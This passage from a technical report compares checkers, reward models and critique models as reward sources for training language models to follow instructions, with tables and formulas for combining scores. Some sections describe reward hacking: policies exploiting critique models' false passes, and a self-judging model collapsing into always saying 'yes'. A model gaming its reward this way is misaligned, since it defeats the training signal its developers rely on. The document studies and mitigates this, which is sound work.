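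Judges from different companies may not provide that independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. It treats n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4.

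These results don't consistently support the idea that similar training makes models err together. Among the open models, judges from the same family had less correlated errors than judges from different families on one dataset and more correlated errors on another. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between frontier models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies still did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so adding more independent judges helps little if they are often wrong.

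The policy and its judge can also share errors, so the judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

Hossain and colleagues studied prompted judges, and Kim and colleagues studied judges that grade answers to questions. Neither experiment included code checkers. However, we don't need a correlation estimate to justify using a checker for a word count, because the program counts the words whatever the reward models have in common.

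### One broken constraint

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark that shows how much this helps. It consists of 444 pairs of answers to instructions with three to five constraints, both hard and soft. In each pair, one answer meets all the constraints and the other breaks at least one. (They called it IFBench, but it is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of that name.) GPT-4o wrote the constraints and the answers, and an automated check chose the pairs, so some labels may be wrong. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system picked the better answer.

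| System | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B reward model | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B reward model | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B reward model | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| RewardAgent | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 |

With 264 pairs, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the largest reward model's 53.8% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is to be expected from a score for overall quality. A person comparing refund emails of 118 and 124 words would hardly notice the difference in length, so a model trained on such comparisons would probably learn little about it.

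RewardAgent, Peng and colleagues' system, adds the results of hard-constraint and factuality checks to the score from ArmoRM, a reward model. A language model first decides which checks the instruction needs. It writes a short Python checker for each hard constraint, repairs any code that crashes and runs it. For factual claims, it looks for evidence only where the two answers differ. The version in the table uses GPT-4o mini for these steps. RewardAgent has no critique model for soft constraints such as a warm tone.

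Almost all of the gain came from running code. RewardAgent scored 75.5% over all 444 pairs, but accuracy fell to 60.4% when Peng and colleagues replaced its instruction-following checkers with a direct rating from GPT-4o mini. ArmoRM alone scores about 63% when its three results are weighted by number of pairs, so adding GPT-4o mini's rating to it instead of the code checks brought no benefit. GPT-4o mini was a weak judge, but even the much stronger reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly in only about 64% of the pairs with one broken constraint.

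The combination also helped when it was used to select answers. Llama3-8B Instruct and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and RewardAgent chose better ones than ArmoRM did on IFEval, CELLO (a benchmark of complex instructions) and TriviaQA.

Peng and colleagues then used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt formed a training pair. When a version of RewardAgent built on small open models chose the pairs, the trained model scored 58.2 on IFEval and 65.7 on CELLO, compared with 52.7 and 58.1 when ArmoRM chose them. Training on ArmoRM's pairs also lowered the TriviaQA score from 54.8 to 51.6, while training on RewardAgent's raised it to 55.3.

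RewardAgent's advantage nearly disappeared when the candidate answers came from other models, in the public dataset UltraFeedback. Its pairs led to a score of 59.4 on IFEval, compared with 58.6 for ArmoRM's pairs, and to a slightly lower score than ArmoRM's on CELLO. All of these results date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the reward models and judges used.

### Reward models and judges in 2026

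A newer and more careful benchmark suggests that reward models still have this weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions, including multi-turn conversations and system prompts, with about seven answers to each. People judged every constraint that a program couldn't check. One answer ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, which avoids deciding whether tone matters more than length.

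The score is a Kendall rank correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. General language models ranked answers in two ways, by comparing whole answers and by judging each item on a checklist of the constraints. A conventional reward model can't use a checklist because it outputs only one score per answer.

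| Judge | Whole answers | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, the best dedicated reward model | 0.133 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.178 | 0.356 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 0.609 |
| Human annotators | – | 0.755 |

The best reward model had a correlation of 0.133, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. On instructions with a system prompt, its correlation was 0.039, close to random.

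The benchmark is designed to exclude the differences that reward models are good at detecting. All the answers to an instruction come from the same language model, and annotators discarded pairs in which the answer that broke a constraint was better written. The low scores therefore don't show that reward models judge overall quality poorly. But the answers in a GRPO group also come from a single model, the policy, and may differ little except in a missed constraint. Wen and colleagues found that judges had more trouble ranking answers from stronger models, so ranking is likely to get harder as the policy improves.

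## What does a critique model add, and how reliable are its verdicts?

Unlike a reward model, a critique model can judge separately whether a refund email is warm and whether it avoids blame, because the developer writes the criterion into its prompt. The accuracy of its verdicts depends a good deal on how many criteria it has to judge at once.

### From prompt to verdict

The prompt normally contains the user's instruction, the policy's answer and a question about the answer. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) put one question in each prompt and tell the model to reply only "yes" or "no". For the refund email, a question might be "Does the email avoid blaming the customer?" A reasoning model analyzes the email before it replies, and might cite the sentence "The account number on your form was wrong" as grounds for a "no". A short program then converts the verdict to 1 or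 0. Some developers ask for a grade instead. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rates compliance with each constraint from 1 to 10, and a program turns the rating into a pass or a fail.

Dash and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, write a checklist of questions for each prompt before training, usually with five to eight items. A checklist can cover the request as well as the constraints, but its questions can be flawed. For example, "Is the response engaging?" adds a requirement that the user never stated, and a question that combines two requirements doesn't show which one failed.

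### Code and critique on the same pairs

Peng and colleagues tested code and critique models on their benchmark of 444 answer pairs before training anything. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better answer. The first column of results covers pairs where the worse answer breaks only hard constraints, and the second covers pairs where it breaks only soft ones.

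| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Many of these figures are far below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because ties counted as misses, though Peng and colleagues don't explain how they scored ties. A word counter gives identical results for two emails that differ only in warmth, so code alone can hardly ever separate them. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those for reward models on the same benchmark, because reward models almost never give two responses the same score.

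Even so, code was about twice as good as QwQ-32B on hard constraints, while QwQ-32B was more than three times as good as code on soft ones. Combining them gave better overall results than using either alone. But QwQ-32B still picked the right answer in fewer than half the soft-constraint pairs. Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large but doesn't reason at length before answering, did worse than QwQ-32B in every column. The test covers only two of the three sources because it didn't include a reward model.

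### What the written reasons are good for

A critique model gives reasons that a developer can check. If the model fails an email for blaming the customer and cites "This is in no way your fault", the developer can see the mistake and reword the question. A training run produces hundreds of thousands of critiques, which is too many for people to read, but other models can read them.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four language models whether an answer met a given criterion, using cases that people had labelled. Where the four disagreed, their majority was right 69.5% of the time, and o3, the best single judge, was right 79.9%. Pan and colleagues then gave the written reasons to two further judges and kept only the cases on which those two agreed, and accuracy rose to 85.4%. Some of that gain probably comes from discarding the cases on which the two further judges disagreed.

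The policy can learn from the text too. GRPO passes on only a number, so a model whose sixteen emails all fail gets no indication of what to change. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called GOLF that uses the critiques as well:

1. The policy samples a group of answers, and each receives a reward and a written critique.
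2. A program collects the failed answers and their critiques into one new prompt, from which the policy writes a group of revised answers.
3. If the original group earned almost no reward, a revised answer that passes replaces one of the failures, so the group again contains a difference to learn from.
4. The policy trains on both tasks, answering from scratch and revising from critiques.

On IFBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.0 before training, 35.7 after ordinary GRPO and 38.3 after GOLF. On IFEval the scores were 83.6, 84.8 and 87.8. Removing the critiques from the revision prompt lowered the average instruction-following score by 3.6%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered it by 2.0%.

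In these instruction-following runs, however, Huang and colleagues produced the critiques by translating the checkers' results into sentences, not by using a critique model. The gains therefore show the value of telling the policy which constraint it missed when that information is nearly always correct. In separate runs on open-ended chat, a large Qwen3 model supplied both the rewards and the critiques. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3 over several chat and writing benchmarks with GOLF, compared with 67.0 for a method that revises each answer using only that answer's critique. GPT-4o scored those benchmarks, so the comparison relies on language models for both the training feedback and the evaluation.

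### One verdict or several

A developer can put the same criteria to a critique model in different ways.

| Form | Question about the refund email | Calls per email |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Does the email do everything the instruction asks? | 1 |
| Joint verdict on the soft constraints | Is the email warm, and does it avoid blaming the customer? | 1 |
| One verdict per constraint | Is the email warm? Does it avoid blaming the customer? | 2 |

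Peng and colleagues used the joint verdict, so an email that blames the customer gets 0 whether it is warm or cold. Dash and colleagues asked about each item separately and rewarded the fraction that passed.

A comparison of overall verdicts with verdicts on single constraints used answers with constraints that code could check, so the right verdicts were known. When judging whole answers, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted 47.7% of those that met every constraint and 33.8% of those that didn't. When judging single constraints, it accepted 87.3% of those that an answer met and 28.3% of those it broke. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which is what a policy can learn from, was 14 percentage points for overall verdicts and 59 for single constraints.

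Some of the overall judge's apparent errors were reasonable objections to the content. For example, one prompt asked for two science fiction books, and the answer listed *1984* and *Brave New World*. The answer passed the format checks, but a judge could fairly reject it because people often classify these books as political fiction.

The larger gap is for a single constraint, and averaging over several constraints shrinks it. For a prompt with five constraints, at the rates above, a complete answer earns 0.87 on average and an answer with one broken constraint earns 0.76. That difference of about 0.12 is slightly smaller than the 0.14 for an overall verdict, but the average is much less noisy. Dash and colleagues prove that if the verdicts on K items err independently, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K). In this example the standard deviation is about 0.15, compared with nearly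 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict, so the checklist will rank the two answers correctly more often. The benefit is smaller if the errors are correlated.

Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, with each kind of reward. Its IFEval score started at 73.9. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, checklist verdicts raised it to 84.2 and overall verdicts to 80.8. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were nearly the same, at 85.0 for checklist verdicts and 85.6 for overall verdicts. Training with checkers raised the score to 88.9.

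The quality of the checklist also affected the score. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score was 75.1 with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4 with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the true constraints as the checklist items. All the constraints were hard, meaning code could check them, so the experiment measures how well a critique model can replace a checker and gives little evidence of how well it judges qualities such as warmth.

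### How often the verdicts are right

*Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several critique models with human experts. The comparison used 100 instructions with hard constraints from IFEval and 100 with soft constraints from CFBench, a benchmark of realistic instructions with many conditions. Three experts judged a small model's answers, and a senior researcher settled serious disagreements.

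In the table, *precision* is the percentage of accepted answers that the experts also accepted, and *caught* is the percentage of bad answers that the source rejected. "Together" means the model judged all of an instruction's constraints in one call.

| Source | Hard: precision | Hard: caught | Soft: precision | Soft: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
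| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, together | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one at a time | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, together | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, one at a time | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, together | 71.5 | 9.2 | 71.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one at a time | 74.5 | 29.6 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

The precision figures look respectable mainly because most of the answers were good. The critique models' results fit a sample in which about 70% of the answers were good and the models accepted nearly all of those. A judge that accepted everything would then have a precision of 70%, and Qwen2.5-32B barely beats that. (The checkers' 96.0% is too high for the same arithmetic, which allows about 93% at most. Zeng and colleagues also call this figure an agreement rate, so they may have computed it differently.)

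When Qwen3-32B judged all the soft constraints together, it caught only 20.9% of the bad answers. Judging one constraint at a time raised that to 54.7%. If each instruction contributed one answer, each percentage is based on about 30 bad answers and could be off by 15 points. But every model in the table caught more bad answers when it judged constraints one at a time, for both hard and soft constraints.

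Larger benchmarks show the same weakness in newer models. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against human labels for 653 constraints. People had marked 555 as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as broken, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time. Judges with good overall accuracy didn't always detect the partly met and broken constraints well. Lee and colleagues also tested consistency by repeating each judgement five times and varying the wording of prompts and answers. Reasoning before the verdict made judges more accurate but not always more consistent.

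Pan and colleagues built a difficult set of 1,452 judgements from cases that had divided four judge models even when each criterion was judged separately. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met criteria and on broken ones, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. These scores are a poor guide to ordinary error rates, because the set excludes cases on which the four models agreed. On a separate human-labelled sample, the four models' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. Models also produced the labels in the difficult set, which matched human judgements in 85% of a checked sample.

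*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports more favourable evidence: GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on single constraints had an agreement of 0.82 with human annotators. The same model had added nothing useful to RewardAgent when it rated instruction following directly, so asking about one constraint at a time may have helped. But a judge can miss failures and still have high agreement if most answers comply, as the 85% baseline in MCJudgeBench shows.

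### Why false passes matter most in training

Suppose eleven of sixteen refund emails are good and five are bad, and a critique model accepts every good email but catches only 20.9% of bad ones, the rate for Qwen3-32B when it judged the soft constraints together. On average it rejects about one of the five. When it rejects exactly one, GRPO gives that email an advantage of −3.87 and each of the other fifteen +0.26, so the four bad emails it missed get the same advantage as the good ones. If the errors are independent, the model accepts all sixteen emails in about 31% of such groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. At a catch rate of 54.7%, it accepts all sixteen in about 2% of groups.

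A false fail also distorts the update, but its effects tend to stay smaller than those of a false pass. If the critique model wrongly rejects a certain kind of good email, the policy writes fewer of them and can still earn its reward with other good emails. But if the critique model wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad email, the policy can earn the reward by writing more of them, and each update makes the error more frequent. The results from *Soft-SVeRL* fit this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B rejected over half of the fully compliant answers when it gave overall verdicts, yet training on those verdicts still raised the IFEval score by about seven points. The policy would learn nothing, however, from a judge that rejected every answer.

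Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of false passes by training with checkers and randomly replacing some rewards with 1. Replacing up to 10% of rewards did no harm, but performance fell as the share grew. A critique model's errors are probably more harmful than random ones, because they depend on the text and a policy can learn the phrasing that triggers them. Zeng and colleagues also found that policies rewarded by a critique model alone earned higher rewards than those rewarded by checkers but did worse on tests, which they attribute to this kind of exploitation. Soft constraints may also be easier to satisfy, which would raise the reward too.

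### The cost of better verdicts

Judging constraints one at a time catches more failures but needs more calls. Prompts in Peng and colleagues' dataset have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of those constraints are soft. Judging each soft constraint separately would therefore take an average of nearly five calls per answer instead of one, though each call should need less reasoning.

Even with joint verdicts, the critique model took up most of the training time. Peng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on eight H800 GPUs, and each training step produced 512 answers for it to judge. Computing the rewards for a batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the step.

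To reduce this, they collected about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts on answers from six language models, along with its reasoning. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, IF-Verifier-7B, to reproduce them, a process called distillation. IF-Verifier-7B runs on a single H800 and takes about 120 seconds per batch, so it uses about a twelfth of the GPU time. A policy trained with it as the judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ-32B as the judge and 77.1 with the same small model before distillation. However, a distilled judge learns from its teacher's verdicts without an independent source of correct ones, so it may also pass answers that its teacher wrongly passed.

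Zeng and colleagues reduce the number of calls by allowing at most one soft constraint in each training prompt. One call is then enough, and its verdict covers only that constraint. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, this cut the time per step from 19.6 minutes to 8.2.

Developers can also run a judge several times and take a majority vote. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding tasks and found that voting consistently helped, but each added vote helped less. Accuracy again fell when judges checked many criteria in one call, and weaker judges were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

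### When the policy judges its own answers

The policy can give the verdicts itself, which removes the need for a second model. When Dash and colleagues tried this with Command R7B, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps, a failure they call *always-yes collapse*. The same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts, so an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the model more likely to say "yes", and nothing in the objective favours the first. The model may also be overconfident about the answers it produces most readily.

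A comparison run helps separate these causes. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy gave the verdicts, the score after 200 steps was 73.8, almost the same as at the start. A judge no better than the policy therefore neither helped nor harmed training, at least for that long. The severe damage occurred when training could change the judge.

Dash and colleagues counter the collapse by having the model give several verdicts on each item, which makes the reward less noisy. They also train the model as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers when its repeated verdicts on them mostly agree. A penalty lowers the probability of a "yes" on items from answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With all three measures and eight verdicts per item, the IFEval score rose to 77.0 after 100 steps. It reached 76.3 with three verdicts per item, and 75.6 without the model's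 own recent answers. These gains are small compared with those from an external judge, although the external runs lasted longer. The method also still depends on labelled examples from outside the policy to keep its verdicts reliable.

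## How are the separate scores turned into one reward?

GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so a developer who has a checker result, a critique verdict and a reward-model score for the same email must choose a rule for combining them. That rule affects which emails the policy learns to write. Four invented replies to the refund prompt, with invented scores, help compare the rules.

| Email | Checkers (V) | Critique model (J) | Reward model (S) |
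|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B: filler with "invoice" in it twice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C: good, but 131 words long | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D: fluent, but blames the customer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

V is the fraction of the two hard constraints that the email meets, and J is the fraction of the two soft constraints that the critique model marks as met. Email B has a J of 0.5 because its filler doesn't blame anyone but isn't warm. S is the reward model's score, rescaled from 0 to 1.

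### One source for each constraint

In VERIF, Peng and colleagues assign every constraint to a source when they build the training data. Hard constraints get a piece of code, and soft ones get a tag that sends them to the critique model during training. No constraint has two judges, so the sources can't contradict each other about the same one. The reward is the average of two all-or-nothing verdicts:

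$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(V^* + J^*),$$

where V\* is 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and J\* is 1 if the critique model accepts it on all the soft ones. Email A earns 1. The other three emails each fail one of the two verdicts, so they all earn 0.5.

The average gives the two verdicts equal weight regardless of how many constraints each covers. On a prompt with one word limit and five soft constraints, half of the reward depends on the word limit, and an answer that meets four of the five soft constraints gets the same credit for them as one that meets none. VERIF also has no term for overall quality.

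### Weighted sums

RewardAgent, from Peng and colleagues' earlier paper, adds a reward model's score to the results of whatever checks the instruction needs:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x, y).$$

Here A<sub>x</sub> is the set of checks that a language model, the *router*, selects for instruction x, and a<sub>i</sub> is the result of check i. For hard constraints, a<sub>i</sub> is the fraction that the response meets. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w<sub>i</sub> to 1. If the router selected only the hard-constraint check for the refund prompt, the rewards would be 1.8 for A, 1.1 for B, 1.4 for C and 1.8 for D.

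The router makes some mistakes. When Peng and colleagues chose the right check themselves, accuracy on their pair benchmark rose from 75.5% to 77.5%. They didn't test the sum as a reward in online reinforcement learning.

Adding the scores lets a high score from one source make up for a low score from another. Suppose the reward-model score runs from 0 to 1 and has weight λ, and the fraction of hard constraints that pass the checkers has weight w. Breaking one of n hard constraints lowers the reward by w/n, so the reward model cannot outweigh a broken constraint if w/n is greater than λ. For the two hard constraints in the refund prompt, w must be more than 2λ, and for six it must be more than 6λ. If both weights are 1, a refund email that breaks only the word limit still gets a higher reward than one that meets both constraints if its reward-model score is more than 0.5 higher.

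However, giving an objective a larger weight doesn't always make the policy prioritize it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on training with several rewards, found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. A policy can learn to write 100 words containing "invoice" twice much sooner than it can learn to write a considerate email.

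### Products and conjunctions

A product gives little credit for one score when another is low:

$$R = V \cdot J \cdot S.$$

Multiplying the three scores gives Email B a reward of 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This resembles Yoon and colleagues' decomposition, which multiplies the probability that an answer meets the constraints by its likelihood as a reply to the request. Peng and colleagues name multiplication as an option for VERIF but trained with the average.

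Multiplying the scores works only if none of them is negative, but a reward model's raw scores have no fixed zero and can be negative. If the reward model gives two emails −2 each, the one that meets every constraint (V = 1) earns −2 and the one with V = 0.5 earns −1, so breaking a constraint raises the reward. The developer has to map the reward model's scores to a positive range before multiplying.

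A *conjunction* requires every source to pass the answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V = 1,\ J = 1 \text{ and } S > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where τ is a threshold for the reward-model score. Guo and colleagues' IFDECORATOR uses a conjunction, and so does Olmo 3 when it requires every check to pass, though only over checkers. With 0-or-1 verdicts, a product and a conjunction are the same rule. No score can compensate for a failure, but an email that is eleven words too long earns the same 0 as a page of filler.

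### Gates

A *gate* makes one score count only when another passes a threshold. To make a reward r<sub>k</sub> depend on another reward r<sub>l</sub>, Liu and colleagues in effect multiply it by a switch:

$$r_k' = g \cdot r_k,$$

where g is 1 if r<sub>l</sub> reaches the threshold t and 0 if it falls short. They recommend this when r<sub>k</sub> is much easier to earn than r<sub>l</sub>. The policy then gets nothing for the easy objective until it has done well enough on the hard one. In their maths experiments, which rewarded both accuracy and short answers, this worked better for the objective they wanted to prioritise than giving it a larger weight.

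Pyatkin and colleagues designed a gate specifically to reduce reward hacking in instruction following. With V as the checker reward, S as the reward-model score and α as a threshold, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

If an answer meets no constraints, the reward model has no influence on its reward. Otherwise the answer gains 1 if its reward-model score S is above the threshold and loses 0.5 if not. How far S exceeds the threshold makes no difference, so a policy can't keep raising its reward by pushing S higher. This removes one incentive for the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

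The condition V > 0 is lenient when a prompt has several constraints, because an answer that meets only one of them still qualifies for the bonus. If V is the fraction of constraints met, an answer that meets one of four and scores below the threshold gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, less than the 0 for an answer that meets none. Using the number of constraints met instead avoids this, because V is then at least 1 whenever the condition holds.

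Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B DPO with this rule, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 family. They set α to 7, roughly the reward model's mean score over a large set of instructions. The table compares the result after 1,100 steps with the results reported earlier.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO, before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
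| Trained with checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the gate | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gate prevented most of the damage to ordinary answers, as the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 1.9 points instead of 12.2. But it also removed most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints, reducing the IFBench gain from 19.1 points to 4.5.

The comparison isn't fully controlled. The gated run sampled 8 answers per prompt, while the standard setup used 16. A policy that has changed less will usually have gained less on constraints and lost less on chat. In the earlier comparison with DPO, a run with checkers alone also reached only 30.6 on IFBench, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. Pyatkin and colleagues report results for one threshold and one reward model, and recommend further work on reward combinations.

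### Judges as constraints

Researchers at Meta had already used checks as conditions on a reward-model score in 2024. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, proposed training the policy to maximise the reward model's score subject to constraints:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\,r(x, y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big((x, y) \in \Sigma\big) \ge 1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}.$$

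Σ is the set of prompt–answer pairs that satisfy every constraint. The last condition limits how far the policy π may drift from its starting point. A *mixture of judges* decides whether a pair belongs to Σ. Some judges are rule-based scripts and others are language models, so the method can use all three kinds of source.

At each step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the program labels an answer as violating the constraints if it fails any judge. The update then makes answers that satisfy the constraints and have high reward-model scores more likely. Two of Xu and colleagues' three training algorithms also make violating answers with low scores less likely. Of the refund emails, only A would count as satisfying the constraints. Its reward-model score would help rank it against other emails that pass every judge, but D would count as violating the constraints whatever its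 score.

This design mainly addresses known weaknesses of reward models. For example, a reward model may give a high score to a wrong maths solution or to a refusal of a harmless request, and a judge can be written for each case. Each task has its own judges, reward model and training settings, so no single set of weights has to work for chat, mathematics and safety together.

Xu and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and compared their method with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They report improvements of 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user requests), 5% on the coding benchmark HumanEval and 2% on IFEval. Coding performance also dropped severely during training with PPO, but not with their method. These results support using judges to limit reward hacking in general, but the small IFEval gain is weak evidence that they improve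 instruction following.

### The four emails under each rule

The table gives each email's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The conjunction uses a reward-model threshold of 0.5, as does Pyatkin and colleagues' gate.

| Rule | A: good | B: filler | C: 131 words | D: blaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers only | 1.00 (+0.58) | 1.00 (+0.58) | 0.50 (−1.73) | 1.00 (+0.58) |
| Mean of V, J and S | 0.93 (+1.21) | 0.53 (−1.56) | 0.80 (+0.29) | 0.77 (+0.06) |
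| Product | 0.80 (+1.41) | 0.05 (−1.41) | 0.45 (+0.09) | 0.40 (−0.09) |
| Conjunction | 1.00 (+1.73) | 0.00 (−0.58) | 0.00 (−0.58) | 0.00 (−0.58) |
| Gate | 2.00 (+0.82) | 0.50 (−1.63) | 1.50 (0.00) | 2.00 (+0.82) |

With checkers alone, filler gets the same advantage as the good email, and training discourages only email C, which the customer would probably have liked. Every combined rule ranks A first and makes filler less likely.

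The rules differ most on D, the email that blames the customer. The gate has no critique term, so it gives D the same advantage as the good email, A. The mean gives D a slightly positive advantage, but only because B lowers the average. In a group of just A, C and D, the mean would give both C and D a negative advantage. So as the policy stops writing filler, training with the mean will start to discourage blame too. The gate would still give A and D the same advantage, however long training continued.

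A developer could extend the gate so that the bonus also requires J = 1. Email D would then get a reward of 0.5 instead of 2, and its advantage would be −0.96, compared with +1.35 for A. But a critique model could wrongly fail a good email, which would then lose the bonus however highly the reward model rated it.

### Scores on different scales

The example puts all three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but raw reward-model scores can be much larger. Suppose the reward model gives the four emails 8, 1, 9 and 8, and the developer adds these numbers to V and J. The rewards are then 10, 2.5, 10.5 and 9.5. The 131-word email now has the highest advantage, +0.73, compared with +0.57 for the good one, because its extra reward-model point outweighs the half point it lost on the word limit.

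*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music notation into programs, describes a general problem with adding scores before normalising. The scores with the highest variance can dominate the advantage, even if the developer gave the other scores substantial weights. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone how much each source influences training.

Scores can also drift during a run. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a reward model alone to train a policy on maths problems whose answers are hard to check by program. The mean score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. GRPO cancels any rise that all the answers in a group share, but scores that can rise this far can also differ more within a group than pass-or-fail results. Drift can also make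 a fixed threshold less useful, because if nearly every answer scores above 7, the gate adds the same bonus to nearly all of them.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each score within the group before adding them:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}.$$

Here k is the source and j is the answer. A final normalisation across the whole batch prevents the advantages from growing as the developer adds sources. Before that step, the advantages for the refund emails are +2.05 for A, −2.14 for B and +0.05 each for C and D. These numbers would be the same if all the reward model's scores were ten times larger, with A at 8 instead of 0.8.

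Separate normalisation also preserves some differences that GRPO loses. Take a group of two emails and two pass-or-fail constraints. If one email meets both constraints and the other meets neither, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better email meets only one constraint. GDPO gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second, so a larger lead produces a larger update. (Liu and colleagues' own figures are smaller by a factor of √2 because they use the sample standard deviation.)

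GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding. In the tool-use test, the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. Another proposed remedy, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, matched GDPO on correctness, but the policy failed to learn the format. None of the three tasks involved soft constraints or a general preference model.

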